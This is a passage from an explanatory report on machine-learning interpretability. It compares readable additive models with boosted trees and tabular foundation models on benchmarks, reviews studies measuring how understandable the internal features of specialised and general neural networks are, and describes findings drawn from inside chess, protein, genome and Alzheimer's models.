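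The graph shows that asthma patients died less often, but readers needed medical knowledge to realise that intensive care was the reason. An accuracy test wouldn't have caught the problem, because the asthma patients in the test data had also received intensive care. Correcting the model could even lower its score on that test. Deleting the asthma column and retraining isn't safe either, since the model might learn the same pattern from a related variable such as wheezing.

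### Where accuracy stands in 2026

Additive models are usually compared with boosted trees, which add up hundreds or thousands of small decision trees, each correcting the errors of those before it. The main versions are LightGBM, XGBoost and CatBoost. Boosted trees are as specialised as a scorecard, but nobody can follow the whole sum.

Both now face competition from much broader models, called tabular foundation models. *Interpretable Tabular Foundation Models via In-Context Kernel Regression* (Miftachov, Charron and Valentin, 2026) describes how an early one, TabPFN, learned from millions of synthetic datasets. A bank gives such a model a table of past applicants and their outcomes, along with the new applicant's details, and the model makes its prediction in a single pass, without any training on the bank's own loans. With the same parameters, it can predict house prices or heart disease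 from another table, so tabular foundation models are general in subject matter, although they handle only one kind of data.

Models that predict from a table of past cases are small by the standards of language models. *TabAbax* (2026) describes one with about 29 million parameters. But to trace a prediction, a reader would have to follow those parameters as they process the whole table. Mislabelled cases in the table can also make predictions worse without any warning.

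The benchmark *TabArena* (2025) compares methods on 51 datasets and gives them Elo ratings, as in chess. A method with a 400-point lead should win on about ten datasets for each one it loses. In June 2025 the best EBM entry had 1,292 points and the best LightGBM entry had 1,532. *TabAbax* reports the rankings for October 2026, when EBM was 58th of 99 entries with 1,254 points. LightGBM had 1,410, and the leader, a foundation model called Kumo-Tabular, had 1,957. By these ratings, LightGBM should beat EBM on about 71% of datasets, and Kumo-Tabular should beat EBM on about 98%. By November another foundation model, LimiX-2-1016, ranked first of 109 entries, according to *Seldon TFM family* (2026).

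These EBM and LightGBM ratings are for tuned versions, while Kumo-Tabular used its default settings. Without tuning, EBM was about level with LightGBM and XGBoost but well behind CatBoost. EBM did worst when predicting a number rather than a category, where its tuned version trailed LightGBM's by 365 points. This is a bad sign for readable models generally, because Billa and colleagues found EBM to be one of the two best interpretable methods for such tasks.

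Elo counts a tiny win the same as a large one, so it helps to look at accuracy too. *Interpretable by Design Tabular Prediction via In-Context Local Linear Learning* (Eisenberg, Berger and Lindenbaum, 2026) tested many methods on four collections of classification datasets. TabICLv2 is a foundation model.

| Collection | Logistic regression | EBM | CatBoost | TabICLv2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CC-18 (69 datasets) | 76.4% | 84.0% | 84.9% | 87.2% |
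| TabArena-Lite (38) | 80.6% | 86.5% | 86.6% | 88.0% |
| TALENT (181) | 73.8% | 77.9% | 79.9% | 83.0% |
| BeyondArena (98) | 78.0% | 82.5% | 82.4% | 83.9% |

EBM was close to CatBoost on two collections and one to two points behind it on the others. It trailed TabICLv2 by 1.4 to 5.1 points. Eisenberg and colleagues trained on at most 1,600 rows per dataset, which probably favoured the foundation model. *Beyond IID* (2026) tested three open foundation models that predate the latest generation and found that they did well on datasets of up to 100,000 rows. Boosted trees and ordinary neural networks did better on larger datasets and in predicting for groups absent from the training data, such as a new hospital.

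On some problems, the choice of model makes almost no difference to predictive performance. In *Target leakage, not model class, explains reported accuracy in survey-based cardiovascular screening* (2026), an explainable boosting machine (EBM) scored 0.843 at identifying people with heart disease, while CatBoost and the foundation model TabICL both scored 0.844. The EBM took a tenth of a second to make predictions for 88,413 people, and TabICL took 19 minutes.

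Rudin was right that a readable model is often about as accurate as boosted trees, but foundation models are now more accurate than readable models on average. The gap of 1.4 points might matter to a lender with 100,000 applicants, since it amounts to 1,400 decisions. Rudin could reply that the advantage of a readable model is that people can find and fix problems in the data, which these benchmarks don't measure because they use fixed datasets.

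### Making a foundation model readable

Several groups have tried to get the accuracy of a foundation model in a form that people can inspect.

Miftachov and colleagues changed the last step of TabICL so that each prediction is a weighted average of the outcomes of past cases. A loan officer could then see which earlier applicants the model treated as similar. Accuracy across 55 datasets was about 82.9%, compared with 83.3% for the standard version. However, the weights were typically spread over the equivalent of 12% to 29% of the past cases, so with 1,000 past applicants the officer would typically have about 120 to 290 files to read. Using only the five nearest cases cut this to five files but reduced accuracy to 81.3%. With either method, the network still calculates which cases are similar in a way that nobody can read.

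Eisenberg and colleagues use a foundation model to write a separate linear rule for each person. They start with a shared rule, then adjust it to fit past cases that the foundation model represents similarly to that person's. Their method came within 1.1 points of TabICLv2 on average and beat CatBoost in 266 of 386 comparisons. On ten of the datasets, the adjustments raised accuracy from 76.1% with the shared rule alone to 89.9%. An applicant can see the sum behind their own score, but a variable with a weight of zero in that sum may still have influenced which past cases the method chose. An auditor also has no single rule to read in full.

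The most promising approach uses the foundation model only during development. In *Selecting Feature Interactions for Generalized Additive Models by Distilling Foundation Models*, Jia, Singh and colleagues (2026) used TabPFN to choose which interactions to include in an additive model. They fitted TabPFN to each dataset, hid different combinations of variables to see which ones it used jointly, and added the most frequent combinations to an EBM. In a comparison of six methods on small datasets with numerical outcomes, this EBM had an average rank of 2.26 (1 is best), compared with 3.30 for XGBoost and 1.63 for TabPFN.

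The finished EBM doesn't need TabPFN to make predictions, and it is as readable as any other EBM with a few interactions. Some of those interactions may involve three variables, which makes them hard to plot. *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026) notes that additive models lose accuracy when interactions among many variables dominate the data, and a few extra terms can't always make up for that loss.

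### Narrow purpose or simple form?

The loan model is readable because its form is simple. If the bank replaced the three-term sum with LightGBM, the new model would have the same narrow purpose and could use the same training data, but nobody could read it.

A narrow purpose makes a simple form possible. The bank needs only three terms because it asks one question with two possible answers, and because people have already turned each applicant's history into a few meaningful columns. No short sum could do the work of a chatbot. But developers can still use broad models, as Jia and colleagues did when they used one trained for all kinds of tables to build a better narrow model.

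The input variables in an image are pixels, which, unlike the columns of a table, have no fixed meaning. The same pixel may show part of a lung in one X-ray and part of a shoulder in the next, so a radiologist would learn nothing from a curve for that pixel. Rudin accepts that using fewer pixels would not help. Text has a similar problem, because a word such as "not" can reverse the meaning of words some distance away. An additive model would need a vast number of interactions to capture such effects.

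This also makes mistakes like the one about asthma harder to spot. Rudin describes a neural network for chest X-rays that had picked up on the word "portable" in some of the images, where it indicated the type of X-ray machine. If the data had been in a table, the machine type would have been a column called "portable machine", and a reader could have seen how much it added to the score.

For images, Rudin suggests building the explanation into the network. One design for identifying birds compares parts of a new photograph with typical parts of training photographs, such as the head or throat of a clay-coloured sparrow, then adds up the weighted similarities to choose a species. These networks have been about as accurate as the ordinary ones they came from, and the comparisons actually produce the prediction, unlike a heat map added afterwards. But only the final sum is simple, because a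 neural network still calculates the similarities. A user can't tell from the score for two throats whether they matched in colour, shape or texture.

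## Do specialised neural networks have clearer internal features?

The few studies that directly compare narrower and broader neural networks disagree about which have clearer internal features. Nobody can read an image network directly, as they could a scorecard, but researchers can test how well people understand its features. People understood the features of a single-task image classifier better than those of four general-purpose models of the same size. On medical scans, however, a general-purpose model had clearer features than a biomedical one. Extra clinical training made almost no difference to the clarity of a text model's features.

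### Testing people on a network's features

For several years, the usual test was a choice between two images. Participants saw nine images that strongly activated a unit and nine that barely activated it, then picked which of two new images activated it more. A unit is a neuron, or a group of neurons that respond to the same pattern in different parts of an image. Guessing would be correct 50% of the time.

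Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, ran this test with more than 1,900 people on 767 units from nine image networks. People were right about 80% of the time, whichever network the units came from, and none of the networks was easier to interpret than GoogLeNet, which was almost ten years old. Two of the comparisons varied the breadth of the training data. Each compared a version of a network trained on ImageNet, about a million photographs sorted into 1,000 categories, with a version trained on 400 million images from the web. The difference in interpretability was too small to matter.

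People's understanding of the units was also shallow. Their accuracy dropped sharply when the test used slightly less extreme images instead of the ones that activate each unit most and least.

Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026), in *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, found a flaw in the test. They repeated it for two of the nine networks, but replaced the strongly activating images with ones that carry almost no information about the unit. People should then have scored 50%, but they scored 60.0% for ResNet-50 and 53.6% for ViT-B/32, apparently by elimination. If the weakly activating images all show corn, for example, a new image of corn is probably the wrong answer. ResNet-50 scored higher in the original study, at 83% to ViT-B/32's 80%. But ViT-B/32 scored about 27 points above its new baseline, and ResNet-50 only about 23. Small differences on this test are therefore very weak evidence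 that one network is easier to interpret than another.

Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel automated the test in *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans* (2024), because paying people to judge all of GoogLeNet's roughly 7,000 units would have cost about $25,000. They replaced the participants with a model that judges how similar images look. For the original networks, its average scores had a correlation of 0.98 with the human ones. They then ran it on more than 70 million units in 835 networks and found that more accurate networks tend to have less interpretable units. But the automated score imitates the choice between two pictures, so it could reward elimination too.

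### Pointing at a feature and describing it

Colin and colleagues designed two tasks that don't offer a wrong answer to eliminate. They used these tasks to compare six vision transformers, which are networks that cut an image into small patches and process them together.

Two of the six models, ViT-S and ViT-B, learned from labelled photographs through supervised training. They are single-task models, although the categories they predict range from mud turtles to traffic lights. The other four are general-purpose. DINOv2 and DINOv3 learned from images without labels, while CLIP and SigLIP learned from images paired with text. These four are about the same size as ViT-B, and ViT-S is smaller.

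The researchers trained a sparse autoencoder (SAE) on each model's activations and tested people on the resulting features instead of on neurons. To choose comparable features, they used the same 559 ImageNet photographs for every model and picked the three features that mattered most to classifying each one. For each feature, participants saw a computer-generated image that activates it, nine photographs that activate it strongly, and heat maps showing where in each photograph it is active.

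In the pointing task, participants then saw a new photograph and clicked where they expected the feature to be. The researchers compared each click with a heat map of the feature's activation in that photograph. A click on a spot with average activation scores 50, and one on the strongest spot scores 100. If 70% of the pixels are below average, a click at the 85th percentile scores 75 because it is halfway between the 70th and the 100th, and a click at the 35th scores 25 because it is halfway between 0 and the 70th. Without this adjustment, the same click could score differently because one feature covers more of the image than another.

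In the description task, participants wrote a short description of the feature and rated their confidence from 1 to 5. An image-and-text model scored how well each description fitted the nine photographs. A language model scored the similarity between different people's descriptions of the same feature.

About 440 people took part. Colin and colleagues analysed 13,400 answers from the 377 who passed their attention checks.

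| Model | Training | Pointing | Fit of description | Agreement | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S | Labels | 80.3 | 0.274 | 0.493 | 3.43 |
| ViT-B | Labels | 86.0 | 0.273 | 0.519 | 3.61 |
| DINOv2 | Images only | 71.0 | 0.259 | 0.433 | 3.68 |
| DINOv3 | Images only | 79.6 | 0.260 | 0.458 | 3.41 |
| CLIP | Images and text | 79.7 | 0.266 | 0.440 | 3.51 |
| SigLIP | Images and text | 71.4 | 0.253 | 0.443 | 3.38 |

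ViT-B beat all four general-purpose models on pointing, fit and agreement. The differences in fit are small in absolute terms but larger relative to the range of scores, which ran from about 0.19 for a description of the wrong feature to a maximum of 0.35. ViT-B still beat all four when Colin and colleagues scored the descriptions with each of six other image-and-text models.

The pointing result is less secure, because a heat map is itself a post-hoc explanation and different methods produce different maps. When the researchers scored the same clicks against a second kind of heat map, ViT-B still came first, but its lead over DINOv3 shrank from 6.4 points to 1.4. ViT-S fell behind both DINOv3 and CLIP.

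The comparison also favoured the supervised models. The photographs used to train the SAEs and those used for testing all came from ImageNet, and the researchers chose features for their importance in sorting images into ImageNet's categories, which is the supervised models' own task. A general-purpose model may have very clear features for reading street signs or comparing textures, but this study wouldn't have found them.

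The last column gives reason to doubt users' own sense of understanding. People were most confident about DINOv2, yet they pointed to its features least accurately and agreed least on what those features were. A hospital that asked its radiologists which model's features made most sense could therefore buy the one they understood worst.

### Labels, locality and accuracy

The supervised models might have clearer features because their task is narrow, but their labels could also explain the difference. People chose and named ImageNet's categories, so training a network to separate turtles from traffic lights favours features that match human concepts. Training on images alone doesn't favour them in this way.

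Another result from Colin and colleagues fits this explanation. They compared each model's similarity judgments with people's, using questions about broad categories, such as whether a buffalo is more like a spider or grass. On one of their two datasets, models that matched people's judgments more closely had more interpretable features, with correlations of about 0.85. Matching people on fine distinctions, such as those between butterfly species, had no clear relationship with interpretability.

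The best predictor was locality, which is high when a feature is active in only a small part of the image. For a heat map with n pixels, the formula is

locality = (√n − sum of values / √(sum of squared values)) / (√n − 1)

With four pixels, a feature that is active in only one has a locality of 1. The locality falls to 0.59 if the feature is equally active in two pixels, and to 0 if it's equally active in all four. Across the six models, average locality had a correlation of 0.91 with pointing, 0.99 with fit and 0.82 with agreement. This makes sense, because a heat map concentrated on a beak gives people a much better idea of what to look for than one that covers half the scene. The correlation with pointing could be partly an artefact, since both measures use heat maps, but the agreement score is based only on comparing people's words.

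DINOv3, whose training explicitly encourages local features, scored 8.6 points higher than DINOv2 on pointing, although both are general-purpose models that learned without labels. That gap is larger than the one between DINOv3 and ViT-B, so how developers train a general-purpose model may matter as much as whether it is general-purpose. *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (2025) also found that penalising a network during training for having too many active neurons made it more interpretable.

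The evidence linking locality to interpretability is mixed. Zimmermann and colleagues looked for a link among individual units and found no reliable one. Colin and colleagues compared whole models, but only six, and the models with more local features may differ in other ways that the study can't separate from locality.

Six models are also too few to settle whether better models are harder to interpret. Colin and colleagues found no statistically significant relationship between interpretability and performance, and describe the two as unrelated. But with six models, a correlation has to exceed about 0.8 in either direction to be significant. The correlations for classifying images and dividing them into regions ranged from −0.48 to −0.77, which would be a considerable trade-off if they held up in a larger sample. The automated study of 835 networks did find a trade-off, but *SemanticLens*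 found that among convolutional networks, an older design, the smaller and less accurate ones were usually less interpretable. A buyer therefore can't infer from a model's accuracy how clear its features are.

### Medical images

Wesp and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders (SAEs) on two models' representations of 909,873 CT and MRI images from 1,844 scans. One model was BiomedParse, a biomedical foundation model, and the other was DINOv3, a general-purpose vision model. If training on one field produced clearer features, BiomedParse's features for these images should have been much clearer than DINOv3's.

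Wesp and colleagues scored each feature by looking at the ten images that activate it most and listing the organs in each image. The score is

M = C × S

C measures how consistently the images show the same organs. It is the number of organs two images share divided by the number that appear in either, averaged over all pairs of images. S measures how specific the feature is to a few organs. It equals 1 − H / log 121, where 121 is the number of organ labels and H is the entropy of the organs in the images, which measures how evenly they are spread over the labels.

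Suppose a feature's top three images show liver and stomach, liver and stomach, and liver and spleen. The first two images match perfectly, which gives 1. Each shares one organ out of three with the third image, which gives ⅓ twice. C is the average, 0.56. Of the six organs in the images, half are livers, a third are stomachs and a sixth are spleens, so H is ½ log 2 + ⅓ log 3 + ⅙ log 6, or 1.01. Since log 121 is 4.80, S is 0.79 and M is 0.44.

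| Organs in the top three images | C | S | M |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the liver, in all three | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Liver and stomach twice, liver and spleen once | 0.56 | 0.79 | 0.44 |
| The same ten organs in all three | 1.00 | 0.52 | 0.52 |
| Only the heart, only a kidney, only the brain | 0.00 | 0.77 | 0.00 |

The last two rows show a weakness of the score. A feature for one cross-section of the abdomen would be perfectly consistent, but it would get only about half the maximum score because many organs are visible there. A feature that responds to every MRI image and no CT image would also represent a single concept, yet it could score zero because the images show different organs.

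Wesp and colleagues tried 32 SAE settings for each model. DINOv3 scored between 0.356 and 0.714 across these settings, and BiomedParse between 0.036 and 0.394. A version of BiomedParse with random parameters scored between 0.038 and 0.202, so under the worst settings the trained model did no better than an untrained one. An AI judge picked the right description for 83 of DINOv3's 100 clearest features and 70 of BiomedParse's. Wesp and colleagues suggest that a rich representation matters more for interpretability than training in the right field.

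DINOv3's advantage is smaller than it appears from these numbers. The score for each setting is the average of its ten best features, out of as many as 8,192. Wesp and colleagues also counted the features whose top images were more alike than chance would predict, using the best overall setting for each model. The counts were nearly equal, with 3,682 for BiomedParse and 3,577 for DINOv3.

The SAEs also differed. In the judge's test, DINOv3's SAE could use about 40 features per image and BiomedParse's about 160. Using fewer features tends to make each one clearer, and BiomedParse itself scored highest for clarity at a setting with half as many. DINOv3's SAEs also reconstructed its activations less accurately, explaining 65% to 84% of the variation, compared with 89% to 94% for BiomedParse. DINOv3's features may therefore have left out some of what was hard to interpret in the model.

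The two models also differ in architecture, so the study can't isolate the effect of medical training. The images showed only normal anatomy, so the experiment doesn't show which model has the clearer feature for a tumour, the feature a radiologist would most want to inspect.

Still, the result is some evidence against the view that training in one field makes a network clearer. The score was based entirely on organ names, so BiomedParse had a good chance to benefit from its field's vocabulary.

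### One text model before and after clinical training

Bouchacourt and Brison (2026) come closest to a controlled test in *Explanations that Transfer*. They studied text encoders, which turn a question or a passage into a list of numbers so that a search system can find passages similar to the question. BGE is a general-purpose encoder. MedEmbed is an adapted general-purpose model, made by training BGE further on clinical data. The two have the same architecture and started from the same parameters, so they differ only in their training.

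Bouchacourt and Brison trained an SAE with 3,072 features on each encoder, using a collection of clinical questions and passages called CURE. At most 64 features are active for any text. A small medical language model described each feature after reading the texts that activate it most and two that don't activate it. The same model then read the description alongside a new text and estimated the probability that the feature would be active. The score is the correlation between these estimates and the actual activations, so a score of 0 means the descriptions didn't help predict activation, and 1 is the maximum.

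They tested the descriptions on new texts from CURE and on five collections not used to train the SAEs. They also tested an encoder from Google's Gemini family.

| Collection | BGE (general) | MedEmbed (clinical) | Gemini (general, larger SAE) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CURE | 0.440 | 0.439 | 0.491 |
| MIRIAD | 0.334 | 0.359 | 0.385 |
| NFCorpus | 0.257 | 0.279 | 0.330 |
| Medical sciences | 0.286 | 0.298 | 0.333 |
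| Bioinformatics | 0.290 | 0.287 | 0.347 |
| Biology | 0.226 | 0.209 | 0.258 |

Clinical training made MedEmbed's features neither clearer nor more obscure than BGE's. The two models are level on CURE, and MedEmbed is slightly ahead on three of the other collections and slightly behind on two. This pattern depends on the kind of description used. When Bouchacourt and Brison used lists of distinctive keywords instead of sentences, MedEmbed's small leads on MIRIAD and medical sciences became even smaller deficits.

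Gemini had the highest score on every collection, but its SAE had three times as many features and twice as many active at once. Its lead is therefore weak evidence that a broader or more capable encoder has clearer features.

The comparison of BGE with MedEmbed would be more informative if the clinical training had changed the encoder more. Bouchacourt and Brison counted 27,585 passages in MedEmbed's fine-tuning data, but MedEmbed was no better than BGE at finding relevant passages in CURE, scoring 52.5 out of 100 against BGE's 53.1. Since the clinical training didn't improve performance on this clinical task, it may not have changed the encoder much internally either. Both SAEs were also trained on medical text, with an objective that rewarded matching medical questions to the right passages, which could have made their features more alike.

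Five clinicians each read 30 feature descriptions paired with passages and judged whether the feature would be active. Their averaged answers were right for 27 of the 30, much better than the language model's modest correlations would suggest. However, the 30 features came from the 60 with the highest scores, so this tested only the best descriptions and didn't compare encoders.

One search in the study shows how clear features can help explain a ranking error. The query asks what laboratory monitoring newborns need while taking oral retinoids, a group of drugs related to vitamin A. The system ranked a passage about acne patients fourth and the passage with the answer 23rd. Features for "laboratory", "retinoids" and "surveillance" all favoured the acne passage, which uses those words repeatedly. Only "infant health" favoured the right one. An engineer can see from this that the system gave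 too little weight to the patients' age. This example used the SAE trained on BGE, the general-purpose encoder.

### When the measures disagree

These studies measured interpretability in different ways, and the choice of measure can determine which model scores as more interpretable. *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues, 2026) compared several measures on features from ViT, DINOv2 and SigLIP, using three kinds of SAE and three sets of images.

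One measure was the similarity of the images that activate a feature. In another, which worked like Bouchacourt and Brison's test, a language model read captions of small parts of some images, guessed what the feature represents, and predicted its activation in other images. The two measures were not correlated. ViT, the supervised model, had the highest similarity score in all nine combinations of SAE and image set, which fits Colin and colleagues' conclusion that the supervised model is clearer. But it had the lowest prediction score in six of the nine, which suggests the opposite.

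The similarity scores may not be a fair comparison, because Chiaburu and colleagues used a different model to judge similarity for each network. ViT may have scored highest because SigLIP, the model used to judge it, tends to give higher similarity scores. The version of DINOv2 they tested was also smaller than the other two networks. The prediction scores have problems too, because a caption leaves out much of what is in an image. In a small user study, they correlated at 0.62 with scores based on people's predictions, but with only 14 images, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from 0.13 to 0.87.

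Colin and colleagues' results deserve more weight because people did the tasks, and because pointing, fit and agreement ranked the six models similarly (correlations of 0.80 to 0.84). There is no comparable evidence for medical images. Wesp and colleagues relied on organ labels and an AI judge, and no radiologist has done the pointing task with features from BiomedParse or DINOv3.

### An experiment to separate breadth from labels

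Most of these comparisons changed several things at once. A cleaner experiment would train four networks with the same architecture and parameter count on the same number of images.

| | Training with labels | Training without labels |
|---|---|---|
| Medical images only | Network A | Network B |
| Images of all kinds | Network C | Network D |

If narrow data makes features clearer, people should understand network A (narrow data, with labels) better than C (broad data, with labels), and B (narrow data, no labels) better than D (broad data, no labels). If labels make features clearer instead, people should understand A better than B, and C better than D. Narrow data may also help only when there are labels, in which case people would understand A better than C, but B and D equally well. Colin and colleagues in effect compared C with D. Wesp and colleagues compared a medical network with D,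 without matching the architectures.

The labels for A and C should have about the same number of categories, since a network trained only to sort images into "tumour" and "no tumour" gets far fewer human concepts from its labels than one trained to sort them into 1,000 categories. If every network is trained on the same number of images, the medical ones, A and B, also get many more examples of each organ. The researchers could repeat the experiment with enough extra images for C and D to include as many medical ones as A and B, which would show whether breadth does any harm when it doesn't reduce the number of medical examples.

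All four networks would need SAEs with the same number of features and the same number active at once. Each network and SAE should also be trained several times from different random starting points, because a difference between two single runs could easily be luck. When Colin and colleagues trained a second SAE on each of their models, only 50% to 84% of the original features reappeared, depending on the model.

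Radiologists would then do the pointing task on new scans, without knowing which network each feature came from. Pointing works better here than describing, because a radiologist can point at a pattern that has no name in the textbooks. Paying people to do the task needn't be expensive. Colin and colleagues paid each participant $2.95, or about $1,300 in total. Radiologists would charge much more, but training the networks would probably still be the main cost.

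Researchers could run a cheaper version of this experiment on text by taking two copies of BGE, training one further on clinical passages and the other on an equal number of passages about a broad mix of other subjects, and comparing their features. MedEmbed has no such counterpart trained on other subjects, so even a clear difference between it and BGE could have come from the additional training rather than from its clinical content.

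## What have researchers learned from inside scientific and game-playing models?

Researchers usually examine a specialised network to find out what it has learned, not to compare it with a broader one. Sometimes they also want to know whether it has learned something that people don't yet know. The best-known cases come from chess, proteins, DNA and blood tests. These fields are attractive because researchers can check their findings against an outside record of facts, such as expert labels on proteins or the results of laboratory experiments. If a feature seems to represent a binding site, they can look up whether there is a binding site where the feature is active.

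### Chess ideas that grandmasters could learn

Google DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself and became stronger than any human player. Its network was not trained on any human games, yet *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2022) showed that many human chess concepts could be predicted accurately from its activations. *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2025) looked for concepts that human players lack.

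AlphaZero picks a move by exploring possible continuations of the game and choosing the most promising. Schut and colleagues compared its preferred continuations with rejected ones in positions where two versions of AlphaZero chose different moves. They represented a concept as a set of weights for the activations in one layer. At every step, the weighted sum had to be at least as high along the preferred continuation as along the rejected ones, or at least as low for plans that prevent something. They chose the smallest weights that met these conditions, which left most weights at zero.

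The 2023 preprint *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* also reports tests of the method on familiar concepts. The conditions held for 99% of new examples when the concept was the presence of a certain piece, but for only 76% when the concepts came from the chess program Stockfish.

Schut and colleagues kept only about 17 of every 1,000 new candidate concepts. They first tried to teach each concept to an earlier version of AlphaZero that agreed with the final version on fewer than 20% of the concept's positions. This step removed 97.6% of the candidates. They then dropped 27.1% of the remainder because AlphaZero's games did not consistently account for them better than human games did.

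Four grandmasters then took part: Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave. Each tried four puzzles on each of three or four concepts, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and then tried new puzzles on the same concepts. The published scores are anonymous.

| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
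| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| All | 13 of 52 | 24 of 51 |

Scores rose on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two. Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a standard error of 0.12. Given how many scores rose and fell, the standard error should be at least 0.3, but a gain of this size would still be unlikely to arise by chance.

It's less clear what the grandmasters learned. Schut and colleagues acknowledge that the grandmasters may just have started looking for stranger moves. When the researchers taught the earlier version of AlphaZero, they compared it with a copy trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games, but no grandmasters studied random positions for comparison. The researchers also defined the "correct" answer as the move AlphaZero chose.

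One puzzle shows what a concept can look like. The grandmaster chose the natural move, which was to bring a bishop to a good square. AlphaZero first moves the bishop further forward, which provokes Black into advancing a pawn, and then retreats it to that square. The pawn's advance weakens Black's king so much that White can later give up the queen for a knight and a bishop, normally a terrible trade. This grandmaster solved none of the first four puzzles for the concept and two of the four afterwards.

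Schut and colleagues find it hard to name these concepts without oversimplifying them. They describe one roughly as "dynamic piece maneuvers that span the chess board", which wouldn't help anyone find the right move, so they taught the concepts through examples. The method also misses any concept that a weighted sum can't express, and it doesn't measure how much of AlphaZero's play the surviving concepts explain.

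### Checking features against a protein database

Proteins are chains of amino acids, and ESM-2 is a domain foundation model trained to predict hidden amino acids in those chains. In *InterPLM*, Simon and Zou (2024) trained SAEs on a small, 8-million-parameter version of ESM-2 and compared each feature with Swiss-Prot, a database of labelled proteins.

Their score, F1, combines precision and recall:

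F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Precision is the share of a feature's activating amino acids that have the label. Recall is usually the share of labelled amino acids that activate the feature. One feature was active on only two amino acids in each tyrosine recombinase domain, a region hundreds of amino acids long. Its precision was 1 but its recall was 0.011, giving an F1 of 0.02. Simon and Zou therefore counted a domain as found if the feature was active anywhere in it, which raised recall and F1 to 1. This is reasonable for a feature that detects one part of a domain, but it makes high scores easier to get.

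A feature counted as matching a concept if its F1 score was above 0.5 on two separate sets of proteins. In the best layer, 2,548 features matched a concept, compared with 46 neurons. The gap is smaller as a share, 25% of features against 14% of neurons, because the SAE had 10,240 features and the layer had only 320 neurons. But the features covered many more concepts, up to 143 of the 433 tested, compared with 15 for the neurons.

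Simon and Zou repeated the analysis on a copy of ESM-2 with its parameters shuffled. None of the resulting features matched a biological concept in Swiss-Prot, which is good evidence that the original matches reflect something ESM-2 learned. But hundreds of features in the shuffled model responded to a single type of amino acid, so researchers can learn little about a model from finding a feature like that.

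Such features can still do well on tests of interpretability. *Towards Efficient Auto-Interpretability of Boltz-1 Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) tested features from a protein-structure model by showing an AI judge five stretches of protein, four that activated a feature and one that didn't, and asking it to pick the odd one out. The study proposed a method for predicting which features would pass, but a much simpler measure worked at least as well: the share of a feature's active positions that held its most common amino acid. A feature may therefore pass because it detects one amino acid, which anyone could read directly from the sequence.

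Across ESM-2's layers, fewer than 20% of the features matched Swiss-Prot concepts. Simon and Zou used a language model to describe other features, and for 1,200 features the median correlation between its predicted activations and the real ones was 0.72. The low share of matches may be partly due to gaps in the database. *MotifAE Reveals Functional Sequence Patterns from Protein Language Model* notes that by 2025, a leading database of short functional patterns in proteins had only about 350 entries, because finding them takes so much laboratory work.

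### A virus detector in a genome model

Evo 2 is also a domain foundation model, but a very broad one. Its developers trained it on 9 trillion letters of DNA from all domains of life, according to *Genome modelling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2* (2026). They trained an SAE on one of its layers and looked for features that were more active on DNA with a known function. Some features marked where the coding parts of genes begin and end, and they also did so in the woolly mammoth genome, which was not in the training data.

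The Evo 2 feature that attracted most attention was active on prophages, which are viral DNA incorporated into a bacterium's genome. It was also active on the short pieces of viral DNA from past infections that bacteria store in CRISPR arrays. The feature remained active when the developers scrambled those pieces, so they concluded that Evo 2 associates the stored pieces with viruses and has not merely memorised viral sequences. The result also means that the feature can be active where there is no viral DNA, so "prophage" isn't quite the right name for it.

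In *LAMBDA*, Lindsey, Pershing and colleagues (2026) tested the feature on 80 bacterial genomes containing 386 verified prophages. In some genomes it was active exactly where the prophages were, while in others it was noisy or active elsewhere. They scored each method with a correlation coefficient, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance.

| Method | Score |
|---|---|
| The single Evo 2 feature | 0.636 |
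| A classifier using Evo 2's activations | 0.680 |
| geNomad, an existing prophage finder | about 0.79 |

One feature came impressively close to matching a classifier trained for the job. A biologist who only wants to find prophages should still use geNomad. Someone who wants to understand Evo 2 has learned about only a small number of features in one of its many layers.

### Fragment lengths and Alzheimer's disease

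In the Alzheimer's case, the model led researchers to a possible pattern they weren't looking for. The company Prima Mente trained Pleiades, a domain foundation model with 7 billion parameters, on human DNA and on methylation, the chemical marks that help control which genes are active. It then used Pleiades to detect Alzheimer's disease from loose DNA fragments in blood. The classifier was trained on data from 81 people, about half of whom had a diagnosis.

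In *Using Interpretability to Identify a Novel Class of Alzheimer's Biomarkers*, researchers at Goodfire, an interpretability company, trained an SAE on the last layer of Pleiades and estimated how much each feature affected the diagnosis. Nine features accounted for most of the classifier's performance, and all nine were strongly correlated with fragment length. The researchers had expected methylation to matter most.

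To check this, they built simple weighted-sum models from different kinds of measurement and tested them on 25 people from another study. The fragment-length model used 11 measurements, chosen from 2,478 candidates.

| Measurements used | AUROC | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Fragment length | 0.78 | 0.56–0.95 |
| Methylation | 0.55 | 0.29–0.79 |
| Cell types the DNA came from | 0.54 | 0.31–0.78 |
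| All three | 0.84 | 0.66–0.97 |

A doctor could read the whole fragment-length model, so the work turned part of a very large network into something like the hospital's risk score. However, the confidence intervals overlap so much that fragment length may not be the best of the three. The simple model's success also doesn't prove that Pleiades uses fragment length in the same way.

Goodfire says that fragment length could reflect the disease or an artefact of how the data were collected. For example, the fragments might differ only because clinics stored patients' blood differently from other people's. On its *Life Sciences* page, the company calls the result the first major natural-science finding from reverse-engineering a foundation model. That claim is premature for a result tested on 25 people, though larger studies are under way.

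### Artefact or discovery?

When a feature doesn't match anything in the record, sometimes the record is wrong. Simon and Zou found a feature that was active on a short pattern called a Nudix box, and also on one protein that Swiss-Prot doesn't label as having one. Their score counted this as a mistake, but another database, InterPro, does list a Nudix pattern for that protein, so the Swiss-Prot label was missing.

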